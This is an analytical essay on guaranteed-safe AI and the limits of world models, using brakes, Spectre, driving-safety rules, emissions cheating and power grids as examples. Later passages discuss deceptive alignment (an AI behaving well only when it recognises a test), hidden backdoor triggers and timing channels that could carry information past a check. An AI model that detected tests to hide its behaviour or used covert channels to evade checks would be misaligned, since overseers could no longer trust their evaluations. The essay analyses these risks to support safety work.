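Engineers can also put an uncertainty set around a neural network's predictions, as Lützow and colleagues did for the hydraulic unit of a brake. If a planner searches the model, the set has to hold for all the plans at once. For a single plan whose prediction error is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, subtracting 1.64σ from the prediction gives a lower limit that holds with 95% probability. For the limits to hold together with the same probability, engineers have to subtract about 3.3σ for 100 plans and about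 5.3σ for a million. They also need to know σ for each plan. They often estimate it by training several networks and measuring how much their predictions differ, but this misses any error the networks share.

*StressDream* (2026) instead steers a video simulator towards bad outcomes and trains the policy on those. These policies succeeded more often than ones trained on ordinary predictions. Any protection depends on which futures the simulator can generate. For example, if the simulator's training videos contain no ice, steering may never produce any.

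### Bengio's distribution over theories

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would assign a probability to each possible theory of the world rather than commit to one world model. It would favour theories that are simple and consistent with the data. By Bayes' rule, a theory's posterior probability, meaning its probability given the data, is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gave to the data.

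*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) uses the posterior over theories to bound the probability that an action causes harm. Using the highest estimate from any theory would be safe if the true theory is included, but some theory may predict harm from almost any action. Averaging the estimates could obscure a correct prediction of harm made by an improbable theory. The paper therefore derives its bounds from how small the posterior probability of the true theory can become.

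One such bound follows from Bayes' rule. If the true theory has prior probability p, then with probability at least 1 − δ its posterior never falls below δp. A safety check can therefore exclude theories whose posterior is below δp and use the highest estimate of harm among the rest.

Suppose that under one theory the road is always dry, and under another each stop has a 1% chance of being on a wet road, where the car crashes. Both have a prior of 50%. After 100 dry stops, the second theory has a posterior of 27%, because the probability of those stops under it is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. With δ = 1%, the threshold is 0.5%, so the check keeps the second theory and still reports a 1% risk of a crash. It drops that theory after 527 dry stops in a row. A model widened only to contain the recorded stops would not include the wet road.

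The method doesn't require exchangeable runs. For example, a third theory might be that summers are dry and winters wet. No number of dry stops in July would count against it, so the check would keep warning about January.

The guarantee depends on the set of theories and their priors. If no theory includes rain, the check approves 20 m/s after any number of dry stops. If the true theory has a prior of one in a million, the threshold has to be a million times smaller than δ, and many false theories will remain under consideration and trigger alarms. A preference for simplicity can make this worse, since a world without rain is simpler to describe than one with rain.

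Nobody can list all theories of the world and calculate their posteriors exactly, so developers would have to approximate them, for instance with a neural network. The bound would then also depend on how good that approximation is. If an AI system proposes plans until the check approves one, this process also selects for plans that the check wrongly approves.

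## Errors that comparison with recordings cannot reveal

A world model can be wrong even if it contains every recorded run, it passes every runtime check, and every search for a mismatch with reality has found none. The remaining ways the world may differ from the model are called the residual gap. More recordings of the same kind do little to close this gap, because the error may lie in a quantity nobody recorded, in people who adapt, in a machine that behaves differently during tests, or in changes the system itself causes.

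### Variables the model lacks

Conformance relations compare only the outputs that engineers have chosen to model. In January 2018, security researchers published Spectre, a group of attacks that exploit what such models leave out. Suppose a program keeps a list of 16 numbers in memory near a secret key. Before returning an entry, it checks that the entry's position is at most 16, and a proof shows that the program never returns any part of the key.

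To save time, modern processors predict the result of such a check and continue before it finishes. If an attacker asks for entry 1,000, the processor may read a byte of the key and use it to look up an entry in a second table before it detects that the check has failed. It discards the results, but the table entry stays in the cache, a small and fast memory. The attacker then measures how long each of the table's 256 entries takes to read, and the position of the fastest one reveals the byte.

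The program returned only values that the model allows, so its outputs satisfied even trace conformance. But the model had no variable for the cache and no output for time. The developers of the verified operating-system kernel seL4 had proved that it stops programs from reading each other's data, but had stated that the proof did not cover leaks through timing.

The hard part is suspecting timing in the first place. Once engineers do, they can record it, add the cache to the model and apply the usual methods. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposes designing software and hardware so that attackers of a specified class provably cannot extract secrets such as cryptographic keys. He makes this proposal in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 essay by Andrew Dickson. It is probably the best answer available, because engineers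 who design a machine can leave out features they cannot model. But a proof against attackers who can measure only time does not cover one who measures power consumption.

Another commenter points out that it is much harder to prove a program harmless to other systems. A program might send a series of ordinary requests that triggers an unknown bug in an old database server on the internet. To rule this out, the proof would need a model of that server, including the bug. Omohundro would verify the server instead, which requires a model of only one machine, rather than everything the program might reach. He grants that older systems will remain vulnerable during the transition.

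### Drivers who brake harder than expected

A model of traffic may contain the car ahead and still be wrong about its driver. Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), a set of rules for automated cars from the company Mobileye, includes a formula for the safe following distance. In the notation of Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, slightly simplified, the distance is

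d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. The rear car travels at v_r, takes up to ρ seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to a in that time, and then brakes at b or more. The front car travels at v_f and brakes at B or less.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, and the rear car keeps a steady speed for half a second and then brakes at 6 m/s². If B is 8 m/s², the safe distance is 10 + 33.3 − 25 = 18.3 m. The engineers control the first two terms, but the third depends on somebody else's car. Koopman and colleagues note that most vehicles are not designed to brake harder than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but some on public roads probably can. Better tyres, new brakes or a driver's greater leg strength can raise the limit.

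One way to choose B is to record traffic. The industry standard IEEE 2846-2022 lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that a safety model must consider. According to *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024), the standard leaves regulators and manufacturers to refine these assumptions. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) takes values from almost three hours of drone video of a university campus in Aachen, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the leading vehicle never braked harder than 2.01 m/s².

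| Assumed limit on the front car's braking | Safe distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| 2.01 m/s², the hardest in the campus recordings | 0.4 m |
| 8 m/s² | 18.3 m |
| 10 m/s² | 23.3 m |
| None (it may stop instantly) | 43.3 m |

For the first row, the original formula gives a gap of zero because it compares only where the two cars stop. Koopman and colleagues corrected it to also require that the rear car stay behind throughout the braking, which gives 0.4 m. That is still far too close, and the result is the same at 50 km/h. The proof depends on how hard people might brake in an emergency, which can't be learned from recordings of how hard they braked on quiet weekdays.

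Certad and colleagues present their limits as "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, meaning it is technically possible and occurs at a credible or measurable rate. Even if all such cases were exchangeable, the next driver would have a 1 in 329 chance of braking harder than all of the previous 328. A car that follows others 30 times a day might then meet harder braking every 11 days.

Engineers could drop the limit and keep 43.3 m, but with cars 5 m long, a lane would then carry about 1,500 cars an hour instead of 3,100. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) treats the assumed limits as a balance between safety and usefulness. Koopman and colleagues warn that calling a value the worst case when it holds only most of the time "simply buries the problem". They would divide driving conditions into many narrow domains, such as a dry flat road or an icy hill, and prove safety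 separately in each. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has picked the right domain. This handles ice well, but it doesn't limit what a driver may decide to do.

No following distance helps if another driver swerves into the gap or crosses the centre line. As *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) explains, a car cannot ensure absolute safety through its own behaviour, so RSS guarantees only that the car will never *cause* an accident. *Vision Zero* (2019) limits the safety guarantee to the case where "all agents comply with RSS". *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), a more formal treatment, adds a "no comet" assumption. Because the model deliberately excludes things that drivers do, it fails reachset conformance, and only a conditional claim about who is to blame carries over to real roads.

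Attackers try to make a safety model fail, which drivers seldom do. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

### Machines that recognise a test

Recordings can mislead even when they measure the right quantity. For example, Volkswagen's emissions software reduced pollution during laboratory tests. Biewer, Dimitrova and colleagues (2022), in *Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space*, call such hidden behaviour doping if someone added it intentionally and it works against users or society. Their method compares the car with itself, so it needs no model of the engine.

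An official emissions test prescribes a driving cycle, which sets the car's speed at every moment. Testers drive this cycle once, then a slightly different one. If emissions rise sharply on the second drive, the software has probably been tailored to the official cycle. Under an earlier definition, a car is clean if the emissions in two runs stay within κ_O of each other for as long as the speeds stay within κ_I of each other.

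This definition is too weak when a human drives the car. Suppose κ_I is 2 km/h and the cycle requires an acceleration of 1 m/s². A driver who starts one second late is 3.6 km/h too slow throughout the acceleration. The two runs no longer count as similar, so from then on the definition permits any emissions. Biewer and colleagues therefore compare both speeds and emissions with the (τ,ε)-closeness and Skorokhod relations, which allow small shifts in time. In their experiments on diesel cars, the new definition exposed a case of doping that the old one missed.

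The comparison is informative only if the software does not detect the altered run as a test. American regulators reported in 2015 that Volkswagen's software also used the position of the steering wheel to detect tests. Nobody steers on a laboratory test stand, so a car that relied on the wheel alone would run cleanly in both cycles and pass. Testers could turn the wheel too, but they would first have to suspect that it matters. It is better to measure emissions on ordinary roads, where the software has no reliable way to detect the measurement.

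AI systems can have far more ways to recognise a test than companies or machines do. Dalrymple and colleagues say that testing alone can't easily rule out deceptive alignment, in which a system detects features unique to the test environment and behaves well only there. A hidden trigger for bad behaviour can even be cryptographically hard to find. Under their proposal, a verifier checks the system's proposed actions, so its good behaviour in tests matters less. But the world model may still be based on recordings of companies or machines that behave better under inspection, and that error would carry over into the verifier's checks.

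### Changes that deployment causes

Recordings from before a system's release cannot contain its effects. Suppose a neural network predicts a car's stopping distance partly from whether the wipers are on. It correctly predicts longer stops when the wipers are on, because drivers use them in rain. A planner that looks for the shortest predicted stop will switch the wipers off, but the road will stay wet. Comparing the predictions with the recordings cannot reveal this error, because nobody in the recordings drove through rain without wipers.

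The University of York (2026), drawing on Judea Pearl's work on causation, distinguishes predicting what is likely to happen from predicting what would happen if someone deliberately changed the conditions. A causal model of the car would make braking depend on water on the road rather than on whether the wipers are running. Engineers can often find such errors by changing the conditions themselves on a test track, but this is harder when the change involves many people at once.

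Suppose a million electric cars each have a 10% chance of charging at any given moment of the night. If their owners act independently, about 100,000 cars charge at once, with a standard deviation of only 300. A model that allows for up to 102,000 would fit years of recordings. Then an AI system that manages the power grid announces a low price at 2 a.m., and 400,000 cars start charging together. Each owner has done something ordinary, but the total was predictable because the owners acted independently, and after the announcement they no longer do.

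A trial with 1,000 cars would add about 300 charging cars to the total, too few to distinguish from normal variation. Engineers could still detect the effect by recording those cars separately, since 400 of them would charge instead of about 100. A gradual release with separate records is therefore much more informative than watching the whole grid. It could still miss effects that appear only on a large scale, such as owners competing to charge before the price rises.

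Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest verifying a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless a new verification succeeds. This limits how long an outdated model stays in use. It works for harms that appear gradually or that people can reverse, but the grid might black out in a single night, before the verification expires.

### Can anyone build the models?

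These gaps are central to the dispute over guaranteed safe AI. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the boldest claim, that building AI systems to satisfy proved requirements is the only path to safe and controlled artificial general intelligence. Dickson replies that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Engineers used formal verification on the landing software of the Mars rover Perseverance, but this guaranteed nothing about the landing. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk in Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of it.

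Dickson's next premise is that guarantees against the worst threats need precise models of bodies, minds and societies. He argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating several years of its effects in a complete human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Measuring the starting state would also be hard, since a map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

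Ammann answered in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a proof needs bounds, not exact predictions. To show that a virus cannot infect people, she would check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair lets the virus in, it is harmless. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable for a conservative model.

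Her example refutes the claim that only a whole-body simulation would do. It doesn't show that the bound is sound, which would require a complete list of proteins, a correct model of each pair, and no other way in for the virus. DNA can also cause harm without a virus, for instance by encoding a toxin. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that about 40% of human RNA is still unknown, which makes any claim of completeness doubtful.

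Omohundro suggests a narrower guarantee, a DNA synthesiser that provably makes only sequences on an approved list. Engineers could prove this without modelling the human body, but they would still need a model of the machine and its attackers, and a biosafety board would have to judge which sequences are safe. One commenter on Dickson's essay objects that Dickson overlooks such modest proposals and treats Dalrymple and colleagues as if they shared the boldest claims.

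### What remains provable about people

The 2024 paper responds to doubts about world models by arguing that a model can include its own uncertainty, which for human behaviour means nondeterminism. Whether safety can still be proved then depends on how the harm could occur. The following car is safe even if the car ahead may stop instantly, provided it stays 43.3 m behind and nobody enters the gap. But if an oncoming driver may cross the centre line at any moment, the car is not safe at any speed, including when it is stationary.

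Persuasion poses a similar problem to the oncoming driver, because a person may do almost anything after reading a message. One commenter asked Ammann how to over-approximate human psychology, and another proposed assuming that nobody can manipulate a person with fewer than N bits of information. Nobody knows a safe value of N, and 20 bits, or 20 yes-or-no answers, are enough to pick out one of about a million messages.

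Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the AI's solution is the only correct one, so that the AI can only give it or decline. That choice can convey one bit of information. But if an observer can also distinguish 1,024 different delays before the answer, the delay can convey another ten bits. A world model that omits timing would miss this channel, and Spectre exploited the same kind of omission. The requirement also can't be met for most advice, which has no unique correct answer.

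Ammann concedes much of this. She thinks the approach is unpromising for chatbots and poorly suited to problems that depend on individuals' actions unless something like the law of large numbers makes the total predictable. She expects it to work better for electrical grids and supply chains. The example of the charging cars shows that even in electrical grids, the total is predictable only while people act independently.

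### Does a dangerous AI imply a good model?

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can threaten humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that this ability would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. The inference is weak because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might use. Even a plan with a 50% chance of success can be extremely dangerous, but a model that is right half the time is useless for a guarantee. The AI's knowledge may also be spread through a neural network in a form that nobody can audit.

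Dickson adds that AI capable of building the models may arrive too late to help. AI has helped with proofs, as he expected. Tegmark (2025) reported in *Provably Safe AI* that the success rate of automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year, and AI agents have since proved far larger results. The evidence on modelling is less encouraging, because most of the world models in the study by Djaffal and colleagues did not match their references.

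The paper's last reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. But it makes explicit only the assumptions someone has written down, and missing variables are not among them. Methods also differ in how much they assume. Restricting what a system can do may reduce the need for an accurate model. For example, a car limited to 5 m/s stops within 15 m even on ice where it brakes at only 1 m/s².

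Dalrymple and colleagues say that if no model is accurate enough to ensure that a requirement is met, presumably nothing can ensure it. Even if they are right, people can still reduce a risk they cannot rule out, as they do by wearing seat belts.

Hatfield-Dodds, who turned down co-authorship of the paper, replied to Ammann that over-approximations that are both sound and useful are not feasible. He also called runtime monitoring an excellent idea that would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. In the second objection, he overlooks that the guarantee holds only if the model is correct, which is what a monitor checks. But the objection is fair as a criticism of the word "guaranteed", which suggests that the claim is unconditional.

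He has bet $10,000 against $1,000 on a small test case. The bet, made in the discussion of Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024), is that nobody will design a mechanical lock, prove that it cannot be picked, and build at least three copies by the end of 2026. If someone does, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick it. Whoever attempts the proof will have to define "picking", and the experts will look for a method that the definition leaves out.
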